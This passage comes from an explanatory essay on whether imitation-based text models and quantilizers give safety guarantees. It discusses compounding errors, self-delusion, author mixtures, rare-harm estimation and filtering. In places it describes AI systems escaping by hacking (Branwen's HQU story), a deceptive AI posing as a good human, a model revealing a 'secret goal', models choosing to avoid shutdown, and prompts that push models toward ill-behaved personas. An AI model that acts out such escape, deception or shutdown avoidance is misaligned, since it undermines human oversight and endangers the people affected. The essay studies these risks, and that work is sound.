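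The other objection comes from Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). An AI system called HQU reads a web page about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns against people in order to make paperclips. Clippy's circumstances resemble HQU's, so HQU assigns a probability of 0.001% to being Clippy. It starts choosing slightly more Clippy-like actions and counts them as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability climbs to 0.1% and keeps rising, and HQU eventually escapes by hacking. The worry for imitators is that a text model might infer that it is in the middle of a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story to its usual end.

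Cohen and Hutter answer that people wrote the training data, so "a person wrote this" is a better explanation of the text than "a superintelligence is acting", unless the opening sets up such a story. Someone could set one up deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose user told it to destroy humanity. Even then, an imitator would write what a human author would write next. Human authors can describe an AI taking over an imaginary world, but they don't know how to take over the real one, even with their keyboards connected to the internet.

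This reply works better for world takeover than for smaller harms. HQU escapes with an SQL injection, a standard attack on badly written websites. Many human authors could write one out in full. If software executes a model's text as commands, a working attack written as part of a story will actually be carried out.

However, HQU is trained on rewards as well as text, so it is not a pure predictor, and the steady rise in its probability of being Clippy depends on those rewards. A pure predictor writing a text on its own chooses Clippy-like actions with exactly the probability it assigns to them. Some of its choices raise the probability that the text is a Clippy story and others lower it, but on average the probability stays the same. If that probability starts at 0.001%, the chance that it ever reaches 0.1% is at most 1%. HQU expects a huge reward if it is Clippy, which biases its choices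 towards Clippy-like actions, so the evidence that it is Clippy accumulates. Selection by a quantilizer could have a similar effect.

### Yudkowsky's distinction between predictors and imitators

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what an imitator does. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2023) argues that human-like output gives little reason to expect human-like internal workings. His argument applies to any model that learns to predict text, not only to GPTs, OpenAI's series of language models.

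The web probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply primes, but a model that predicts it has to factor the products, which is much harder. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to anticipate the experiment's outcome. People spend hours or days writing passages that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word. The model also has to predict which errors people will make, but it need not be error-prone itself, just as an actress can reproduce a character's errors perfectly without being error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are learning a task that is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do.

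Several readers objected. One pointed out that the title is about what GPTs are, while the examples only show what they are trained to do, and a system might still solve a prediction task in a human-like way. The same reader questioned the comparison of difficulty, arguing that more intelligent people are better at the things people try to do, so the task of being a human isn't capped at human intelligence either. Another reader accepted the broader conclusion but called this step of the argument invalid.

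Defenders read the claim more modestly, as saying that the training objective keeps rewarding improvements beyond human ability, so nothing in it makes a model stop at the human level. One defender added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of π, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. By 2024, one reviewer considered the question academic, because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. The question still matters for anyone who wants to use a purely pretrained model as a base.

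The modest claim seems right, and it is compatible with most of Cohen and Hutter's case. As long as the actress stays in character, her private thoughts don't affect the audience. Yudkowsky also argues that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might, but they make a related point: a planning subroutine only returns a plan, which has no effect until something carries it out. An imitator uses the plan to predict what a person would do. They add that it only needs to simulate ordinary human planning, which is a bit lazy.

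The distinction matters more for carefulness. An engineer tests a valve, then writes that it held under pressure. A text model can write the same sentence without a test, and it may be an excellent prediction, because engineers' reports often contain ones like it. The engineer's report records the result of careful work but leaves out most of the work. The missing test doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know how the report continues, but it could harm someone who relies on the valve.

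### Errors that compound

A predictor that is nearly always right about people can still go badly wrong when it acts, because its actions determine the situations it faces next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this effect. Suppose an imitator errs with probability e per step in the situations that demonstrators reach. If its errors didn't affect the situations it faced later, it would make Te errors on average over T steps. But, as with Carey's cloned players, one error can take it outside the situations it learned from, where its error rate may be much higher. In the worst case, the expected number of errors is about T²e.

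*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a short calculation. The first error comes at step t with probability e(1−e)^(t−1). If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it gets T−t+1 steps wrong, counting the first. Multiplying these and adding up over all t gives about T²e/2 when Te is small. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected numbers of errors are:

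| Steps | Errors have no further effect | Imitator never recovers | T²e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Growth with the square of T is the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss need only grow in proportion to T when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The result assumes that the imitator uses one network for every step, that some setting of the network matches the demonstrator exactly, and that training uses the same logarithmic loss as language model training. The sum of this logarithmic loss over a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so training fits entire sequences and not just separate steps.

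In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase with the length of the task. A language experiment gave a broadly similar but less clear result. When demonstrators sometimes act at random, as people do, the shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length unless the task allows recovery from a bad action.

No practical network can exactly match the distribution of all text on the web. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that even if some setting of the network is very close to the target over whole sequences, next-token prediction can choose a setting whose squared distance from the target is larger by a factor proportional to sequence length. They prove that every training objective that adds up a loss for each token has this problem in the worst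 case. Other methods avoid it in principle but take an impractical amount of computation.

The guarantees for exact matches are also weak for large networks. For a network with M possible settings and n recorded sequences, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator and people is at most 2·ln(M/δ)/n. (This distance compares the square roots of probabilities.) If people cause a disaster with probability p and the distance is d, the imitator causes it with probability at most (√p + d)². With only two possible settings and 95% confidence, about 7.4 million sequences are enough to keep the imitator's probability of a one-in-a-million disaster below four in a million. But for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the same guarantee takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ sequences. Real networks usually do much better than such bounds, but then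 we have to rely on testing for assurance.

Language models also make more errors on long tasks when the conversation already contains errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers also edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the researchers scored each addition separately. The effect was no weaker in larger models.

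When a document is full of arithmetic errors, a text predictor is arguably correct to predict more of them, because the writer is probably bad at arithmetic. A person who notices a mistake, by contrast, usually tries harder.

Sinha and colleagues found that "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, did not have this problem. But developers usually train thinking models with reinforcement learning, so a purely pretrained base may still have it. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models that only had to add one to a written counter succeeded where models keeping the running total had failed.

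### Actions as evidence about hidden facts

A predictor's own mistakes can mislead it about the author's competence. Its actions can also mislead it about the world, even if it predicts the demonstrators perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that leave out what the expert knew, and every box opened in those records contains a prize. When the model acts, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

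A medical example shows how this can affect a safety guarantee. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin. Nurses ask every patient about allergies but don't put the answers in the record. They give penicillin to all patients without the allergy and, by mistake, to one in a thousand of those who have it. The other allergic patients get a different drug.

A perfect predictor of these records gives penicillin to 90% of patients, as the nurses do. But it has no information about who is allergic, so 9% of all its patients are allergic and get penicillin anyway, compared with 0.01% of the nurses' patients. The predictor does this harm 900 times as often, even with q = 1 and no errors in predicting the records.

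Taylor's inequality still holds, but it compares the agent with its base in the same situation, and the patient's answer is part of the situation. For an allergic patient, the nurses choose penicillin 0.1% of the time and the predictor 90% of the time. Testing the predictor on held-out records would not reveal this difference, because the records don't show which patients were allergic.

After giving the drug, the predictor makes a second mistake. In the records, a patient who received penicillin almost certainly had no allergy. If the predictor treats its own choice as a nurse's, its probability of an allergy falls from 10% to about 0.01%. Suppose the patient then develops a rash, as 80% of allergic patients and 2% of others do on penicillin. The rash multiplies the odds of an allergy by 40, but this only raises the probability to about 0.4%. The predictor would probably continue the treatment,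 as a nurse would for a patient who had said there was no allergy.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions. An observed choice by a nurse is evidence about what the nurse knew. A choice that the model made without that knowledge is evidence of nothing except that the drug was given. In the notation of causal inference, P(allergy | do(penicillin)) = P(allergy), where "do" marks a variable that someone set from outside. The model drops the probability of its own action from Bayes' rule and learns only from the consequences:

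| Probability of an allergy | Own action as evidence | Own action as an intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before treatment | 10% | 10% |
| After giving penicillin | 0.01% | 10% |
| After a rash appears | 0.4% | 82% |

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so choosing a machine and losing still doubles them. In two of three runs of 20 plays, the model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it kept playing a machine that paid out only five times. When the simulation treated the model's choices as interventions, the model was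 mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

The remedy corrects what the model infers from its actions, but it doesn't supply the missing fact. Ortega and colleagues note that the resulting agent in effect guesses the hidden fact, choosing each possibility in proportion to its probability, and acts as the expert would if the guess were true. This is a reasonable way to learn about slot machines, where a wrong guess does little harm. In the hospital, 9% of patients still get penicillin on the first dose despite being allergic. A careful nurse who didn't know whether a patient was allergic would ask, but the records give the predictor no examples of asking.

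Web text leaves out much of what its authors knew, such as what they had measured and whom they were writing to. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of an expert who trades shares profitably using private information. A model trained on the trades but not the information can come to predict a profit whatever it buys. The same problem can arise with the author's identity. If the model's own output names Maxwell as the author, the model may continue the text as if Maxwell were writing it.

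### When self-delusion does not arise

Self-delusion does not arise if nothing relevant is hidden from the model, and it is slight if later observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this. When a model writes fiction by itself, whatever it writes about a character is true in the story, so there are no outside facts for it to get wrong. Self-delusion becomes a problem when a patient, a market or a user responds according to facts that the model's words did not change.

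Giving an imitator more observations doesn't always help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a driving imitator that can see the brake light on the dashboard. The expert brakes for hazards, and braking turns on the light, so the light predicts that the expert will keep braking. The imitator can learn to brake in response to the light rather than to hazards. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which wind affects both a compass and the expert's steering, so the compass seems to explain the turns. The paper uses a causal diagram that separates what the imitator can observe from what only the expert can.

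Developers can train a model to treat its actions as interventions if they have an expert who knows the facts hidden from the model. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the model acts, and the expert then says what they would have done there. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's action, while the model's own action stays in the history. DAgger, an older method for reducing compounding errors, also uses an expert's answers about situations the imitator gets into. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the imitator's predictions approach perfection, but when facts are hidden from the model, training still requires the expert however much data the model has.

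Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert here. Once the model acts differently from the person in a record, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Even a dataset of every possible sequence has this problem, so developers have to add assumptions about what the demonstrators knew. How to do this when training large sequence models was an open problem in 2021, according to Ortega and colleagues.

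Recording the missing fact is sometimes much easier. If the nurses wrote down each patient's answer before choosing a drug, a perfect predictor whose input included that answer would give penicillin to one in a thousand allergic patients, as the nurses do.

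## A web-text model prompted to write as a good person

For most jobs, nobody has recorded both what careful people did and what they knew. A pretrained text model can attempt almost any task, so a developer might try to make the model imitate a careful person instead. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, proposes doing this with a prompt that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", names the task, and introduces the person's own description of how they intend to do it. The model then writes the description.

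The post's intended base is the distribution of actions a good human would take when attempting the task. The post proposes to quantilize by best-of-N sampling, with N = 1/q. With a single sample, the system is no more powerful than a random good person and, according to the post, very unlikely to take over the world. But the post also points out that, even before any selection, the model might write as someone who thinks of themselves as good but is not so good, since that person satisfies the prompt too.

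### Who might be writing

A pretrained text model predicts how a document that opens with the prompt would continue, and many kinds of author could have written such a document. Its distribution over answers is therefore a mixture:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) · P(text | author)

The sum is over kinds of author, where "author" covers the purpose of the writing as well as the person, since a nurse writes differently in a shift report and in a short story. Strictly, the second factor also depends on the prompt, because each author's text has to continue it. A model that predicts a large collection of documents well will behave roughly as if it calculated this sum, even if it doesn't do so explicitly.

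Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a pretrained model learns to simulate the characters in its training text, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. A prompt then makes some of these characters more probable than others.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) measured one such shift. They trained models on documents preceded by the address of their source website, leaving the addresses out for the last 10% of training. They then sampled 4,096 short texts with no prompt and 4,096 with the address of English Wikipedia as the prompt. Texts sampled with the Wikipedia prompt had an average toxicity score several times lower than texts from an ordinary model with no prompt. The prompt also lowered the score of an ordinary model, which had not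 been trained with addresses as labels, but by less.

A prompt can change who seems to be writing, but it is less clear that "You are a good person" makes the model write as a careful person would. Real plans seldom open by stating that their author is good. Such a sentence is probably more common in role-playing games, writing exercises and instructions to chatbots. If so, the prompt makes fiction more likely as well as good intentions.

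Suppose the task is to shorten a clinic's waiting list, and the score is the reduction in waiting time that a plan promises. All of the following authors could have written a plan that fits the prompt:

| Author | Plan | Result if the clinic carries it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful administrator | Add evening sessions and phone patients to confirm appointments | Waits get somewhat shorter |
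| Boaster | Halve every appointment, which supposedly worked wonders elsewhere | Doctors miss diagnoses |
| Careless adviser | Skip allergy questions for returning patients | Some patients receive drugs that harm them |
| Satirist | Stop writing names on the list | The list is empty and patients go untreated |
| Novelist | Break into the regional booking system and move the clinic's patients to the front | Sicker patients elsewhere wait longer |

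Some authors are too rare to show up in a modest number of samples. The most worrying example in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good and capable human. Training text contains many fictional AIs with hidden motives, and models draw on them. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that the model's assistant training would have encouraged that goal, and think the model took it from fictional AIs in its pretraining text.

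### A plan on paper and a plan carried out

The model is prompted to describe what someone intends to do. The satirist's plan causes its hidden harm when a person or a program carries it out, not while it is only text on a screen.

A text model's base has no accident record like the one people build up by doing a job, because nobody carried out most of the plans described on the web. This is true even if every document in its training data was harmless as a document. If a million people read a thriller in which a doctor cuts a hospital's power, and none of them is harmed, that is no evidence that cutting the power is safe.

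The plans that careful people write down may be less safe than the ones they carry out. A hospital administrator might post a plan on a blog, then drop it after a nurse points out that it would delay urgent cases. The post stays online, and a system that executes text like it would act without giving anyone a chance to object. Having a person review each selected plan before the system acts would restore part of this check. But the reviewer would see only the plan selected from many, and some plans are selected because their flaws are hard to see.

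### What selection does to the mixture

Suppose that reckless or fictional authors write 0.1% of the answers and careful authors write the rest. Suppose also that the quantilizer keeps only answers above a certain score, which half of the reckless or fictional answers reach but only one in a thousand careful answers do. A gap this large is possible when the score depends only on the text, because careful people mention costs and delays, while someone inventing a plan can claim any result.

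Of all answers, 0.1% × 0.5 = 0.05% are reckless or fictional and reach the threshold, and 99.9% × 0.001 = 0.0999% are careful and reach it. The kept fraction q is their sum, about 0.15%. A third of the kept answers are therefore reckless or fictional, even though someone who read a hundred ordinary samples would probably have found nothing wrong with the model.

The same calculation in terms of odds makes the cause easier to see. Before selection, the odds that an answer is reckless or fictional are 1 to 999. Reaching the threshold is 500 times as likely for those authors, so it multiplies the odds by 500 and brings them to about 1 to 2. A very high score is evidence about who wrote the answer. The result is sensitive to how common the bad authors were to begin with:

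| Reckless or fictional share of the base | Kept fraction q | Their share of the kept answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.60% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 0.105% | 4.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |

Taylor's bound holds in every row. With q at 0.15%, no answer can become more than about 667 times as likely as it was under the base, and the reckless and fictional answers became about 334 times as likely. But the bound on expected hidden harm is a multiple of the prompted model's own expected hidden harm, averaged over all its authors and assuming that someone acts on the text. Careful people at work might cause one disaster in a million tries, and the prompted model's expected harm is larger by an unknown amount.

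One commenter on the post objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden harm has no upper limit. The post's author agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's bound only needs the average harm under the base to be finite, but the objection is still a good one for text models, because a rare enough author can account for most of that average without ever appearing in a test. An author with a probability of one in a billion, whose plan would do a billion units of harm, adds one unit to the expected harm.

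The comparison looks much worse if the trusted base is web text in general rather than the prompted model. Ryan Carey, who ran the experiments on recorded play, pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted text model is already a kind of quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt. Conditioning on a prompt with probability π can make a document up to 1/π times as likely, just as keeping a fraction π of the base can. For a prompt of 25 tokens, each with a probability of about one in ten, π is about 10⁻²⁵. Even if web text were extremely safe on average, a factor of 10²⁵ would leave no useful guarantee. A prompt about good people probably selects for better documents rather than the worst ones, but that is an expectation about the model and doesn't follow from Taylor's theorem.

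### Estimating how often rare outputs occur

The unknown cost would matter less if developers could measure it. With ordinary sampling, they can tell a 1% share of reckless authors from a 0.1% share if they have a few thousand answers and a good judge. For rarer outputs, researchers have developed several methods that need fewer samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small number of prompts to forecast the worst case over many more. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often tiny but above zero, so it is informative even when every sampled answer looks fine. They found that −ln p, where p is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, tends to fall as a power of n. For example, if −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts and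 8 for the worst of 1,000, it should be about 4 for the worst of 10,000 and 2 for the worst of 100,000. From 100 prompts to 100,000, p would rise from about one in nine million to about 14%.

Their method fits this curve to the ten highest values in the test set and extends it. They tried it on two Claude models from 2024 and the pretrained versions of both, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tested for the worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were this close, and 34% were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling many answers for every prompt took a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on later prompts from a different distribution than the test prompts.

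In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They first gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they drew 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A quantilizer with a small q also works from a large pool of samples, so its pool may contain harmful answers that almost no user would ever see.

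Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original 0.01%, each occurrence gets a weight of one thousandth. They estimated probabilities of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. It will usually underestimate the probability of any kind of harm that the unsafe version seldom produces.

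Angell and colleagues' most troubling result for the "good person" prompt is how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was about one in a million, but the worst rewording raised it to 19%. A developer who measures the base on one phrasing of a task therefore can't assume that the rate holds for another. Measuring many phrasings does help, since estimates from 30% of the rewordings gave good predictions of the worst cases among the other 70%.

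Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method moves towards severe behaviour in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the previous one, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote extremely long answers. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token representations, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

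Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, worked with a small model trained on simple children's stories. In a million samples, it continued one story about a girl and an old cabinet in a toxic way about once in 80,000 tries. Their method starts many stories, pauses them at intervals, and makes more copies of those that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome. It gives each copy less weight to keep the estimate correct on average. With 14,336 samples per run, the better variants' estimates averaged within 5% of the true rate over 40 runs. But the estimates from single runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the best variant was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

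The new method's advantage was clearer when the definition of harm changed after sampling. Liu and colleagues reused the old samples from another story but lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the true rate of harm from 0.004% to 0.029%. Two methods that had concentrated on the original kind of harm, including that of Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low. The best variants of the new method stayed within about 2%. This matters for hidden costs, because designers often realize only later that something counts as harm.

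All of these methods need a judge that can recognize the event. Software can count tokens and detect insults, but the harm in the boaster's plan for the clinic depends on which diagnoses the doctors would miss. A judge that reads only the text may count the plan as safe. More samples would then make the estimate of the base's harm more precise, but it would still be too low.

### Filtering before selecting

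A developer with a fairly good judge of harm would probably use it to remove bad answers, not just count them. A common pipeline samples N answers, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studied what happens to the unsafe answers that the filter misses.

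Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. Amplification is the further increase in risk from choosing the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than every safe answer. Best-of-N returns one of them whenever at least one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. If a better filter reduces the share, the number of samples needed to reach the same risk grows roughly in proportion. At a share of one in a million, 500 samples would produce an unsafe winner only 0.05% of the time, but several million would almost always produce one.

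In their toy problem, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. Unsafe candidates score lower on average than safe ones, but their scores vary much more. As N rises from 1 to 8,192, the chance of returning an unsafe candidate rises from 2.3% to 99.96%. A quantilizer on the same filtered candidates would choose an unsafe one about 5% of the time at q = 0.1, 34% at q = 0.01, and almost always at q = 0.001. So selection still needs to be limited after filtering.

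The effect was smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another model to judge whether the winners were safe. With one reward model, the share of unsafe winners rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter decisions, it fell to 6.8%.

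The researchers traced this difference to competition between safe and unsafe answers. At N = 256, only 1.6% of winners were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter, with either reward model. An unsafe answer outscored an available safe one 11.7% of the time with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second. In the clinic example, this corresponds to whether boasters score higher than careful administrators. A score that rewards realistic plans could make selection safer than random sampling, at least until N is large enough for selection to find the score's remaining errors.

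Wachi and colleagues also tested a method that penalizes moving too far from the filtered distribution. They prove that its chance of returning an unsafe answer has an upper limit independent of N. A quantilizer with a fixed q also has such a limit, by Taylor's bound. Neither method reduces the share of unsafe answers that pass the filter. With the second reward model, 8.7% of the penalized method's winners were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N.

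### Whether power and danger rise together

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds little to the safety of a text model, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful than the model also makes it more dangerous. A smaller q moves the system towards answers that good people rarely give, and asking for unusual ability moves it towards unusual authors. The post also argues that the gain is small for the computation required. A q of 0.15% takes about 667 samples per answer and provides log₂ 667 ≈ 9.4 bits of selection. Training a larger model for longer might achieve the same improvement more efficiently.

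The claim is right about the guarantee, which always weakens as q falls, but actual harm rises only when the score favours harmful answers. If the task is to prove a theorem and software checks every step, overclaiming doesn't help an answer pass, so selection doesn't favour reckless authors. The clinic example is different because the score depends on what a plan promises, and the promise can't be tested without carrying out the plan.

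One commenter thought that the post made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a model of human behaviour, such as maximizers, not safer than the text model itself. The commenter thought quantilizers make sense when the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much selection, and expected flaws in the training distribution to matter more than the trade-off between selection and safety. In the arithmetic above, selection multiplies the effect of those flaws. A base with 0.1% reckless authors may be acceptable when people read its answers one at a time, but unacceptable once selection makes those authors 334 times as likely.

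The same commenter suggested saving computation by training a second model on the selected answers, so that each new answer takes one sample rather than hundreds. But the second model would learn the selected mixture, in which a third of the authors are reckless or fictional. Marks and colleagues argue that training a model on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people. A model trained on the selected plans for clinics might therefore become more reckless on other tasks too.

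### Better prompts and better training text

A longer prompt can reduce the odds of a reckless or fictional author much more than the words "good person" can. Suppose the prompt includes ten sentences from the clinic's own safety procedures, and a careful author is twice as likely as a reckless or fictional one to write each of them. If the sentences are independent evidence, together they divide those odds by about 1,000. In the earlier example, the share of kept answers from a reckless or fictional author would fall from a third to about 0.05%.

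By the same arithmetic, a prompt can make bad behaviour more likely. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. It proves that, if suitable sentences keep distinguishing the two, a long enough prompt of them makes the model behave almost exactly like the ill-behaved component. The required length grows only with the logarithm of that component's initial rarity. If each sentence doubles the odds of the ill-behaved component, 20 sentences bring it from one in a million to about even odds, and 30 make it about a thousand times as likely as the well-behaved one. A task description that includes emails or web pages from strangers could contain such sentences.

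Good prompts remove people who write differently from careful professionals, but a novelist who has researched hospital procedures would be about as likely to write those ten sentences as a real administrator, and so would a fraud or the deceptive AI in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The remaining bad authors are therefore mostly those whose plans look careful, and such plans are the hardest for a filter or a reviewer to catch.

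Developers can also change the text the model learns from. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to score the training text and trained language models to predict text given its score. Generating text conditioned on a good score reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten. In the earlier example, a tenfold reduction in reckless and fictional authors lowers their share of the kept answers from 33% to 4.8%. This only works if the reward model gives bad text a low score. A dangerous plan that it scores highly stays among the good examples, like the unsafe answers that pass a filter.

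Labels make a model easier to steer in any direction. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), which compares several kinds of label, warns that people could also use them to produce harmful or untruthful text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how descriptions of AI in the training text affect a model's behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and, before any assistant training, asked them to choose between two actions in the role of an AI assistant. One action, such as avoiding a shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many goals.

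| Training text | Misaligned choices | On topics the added documents did not cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, even though the added documents made up about 1% of the training text and the filter removed more than 9% of the documents. The good examples still made a difference after assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

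A similar approach for the "good person" prompt would be to add many realistic accounts of careful people at work, including the checks they make and the plans they drop. This might work, but Tice and colleagues tested AI characters, and their models only chose between two written options. The 9% rate also came from questions designed to be tempting, so it doesn't measure how often a model would write a dangerous plan for an ordinary task.

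## Asking a text model for work beyond any human author

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also considers a more demanding prompt, for "a good and extremely capable person". According to the post, this should give top human performance but be somewhat less safe, since a very capable biologist might invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. If the system then selects the best of many samples, the winning plan might come from that biologist on the best day of their life, from a biologist more capable than anyone alive, or from the deceptive AI that the post warns about. Taylor's argument relies on the safety record of real people, which becomes weaker evidence about the likely author as the required skill rises.

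### Inferring the author from the demanded skill

A good document predictor treats the difficulty of a piece of work as evidence about who wrote it. Suppose a prompt is the opening of a paper that announces a proof. Before the theorem is named, the predictor assigns a 97% probability to the author being a mathematician and 1% each to a novelist, a fraud and an AI system. Bayes' rule then multiplies each probability by the chance that such an author would announce a proof of that theorem, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

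For a textbook exercise, let that chance be the same for all four. For a strong new theorem, let it be 0.1% for the mathematician, 5% for the AI system, and 10% for the novelist and the fraud. For a famous open conjecture, it falls to one in a million for the mathematician and 1% for the AI system. It stays at 10% for the other two, because a false claim is no harder to make about a famous conjecture. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works:

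| The paper announces a proof of | Mathematician | Novelist | Fraud | AI system | AI share of valid proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A textbook exercise | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A strong new theorem | 28% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 34% |
| A famous open conjecture | 0.05% | 48% | 48% | 5% | 99% |

The last column assumes that mathematicians and AI systems announce only valid proofs, and that novelists and frauds never have one.

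The mathematician starts out 97 times as likely as the AI system to be the author, but for a proof of the famous conjecture, the AI system is about 100 times as likely as the mathematician. If nobody checks the proof, the author is most probably a novelist or a fraud. A prompt that merely demands great skill therefore tends to produce text that claims that skill. Checking the proofs removes the fiction and fraud and leaves mostly papers by AI systems. With an ideal predictor, demanding a valid proof in the prompt has the same effect as using a quantilizer to draw many papers and keep the valid ones.

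In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend), and it wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report", a reference to a research group, it wrote a report presented as a full solution. They point out that nobody could tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

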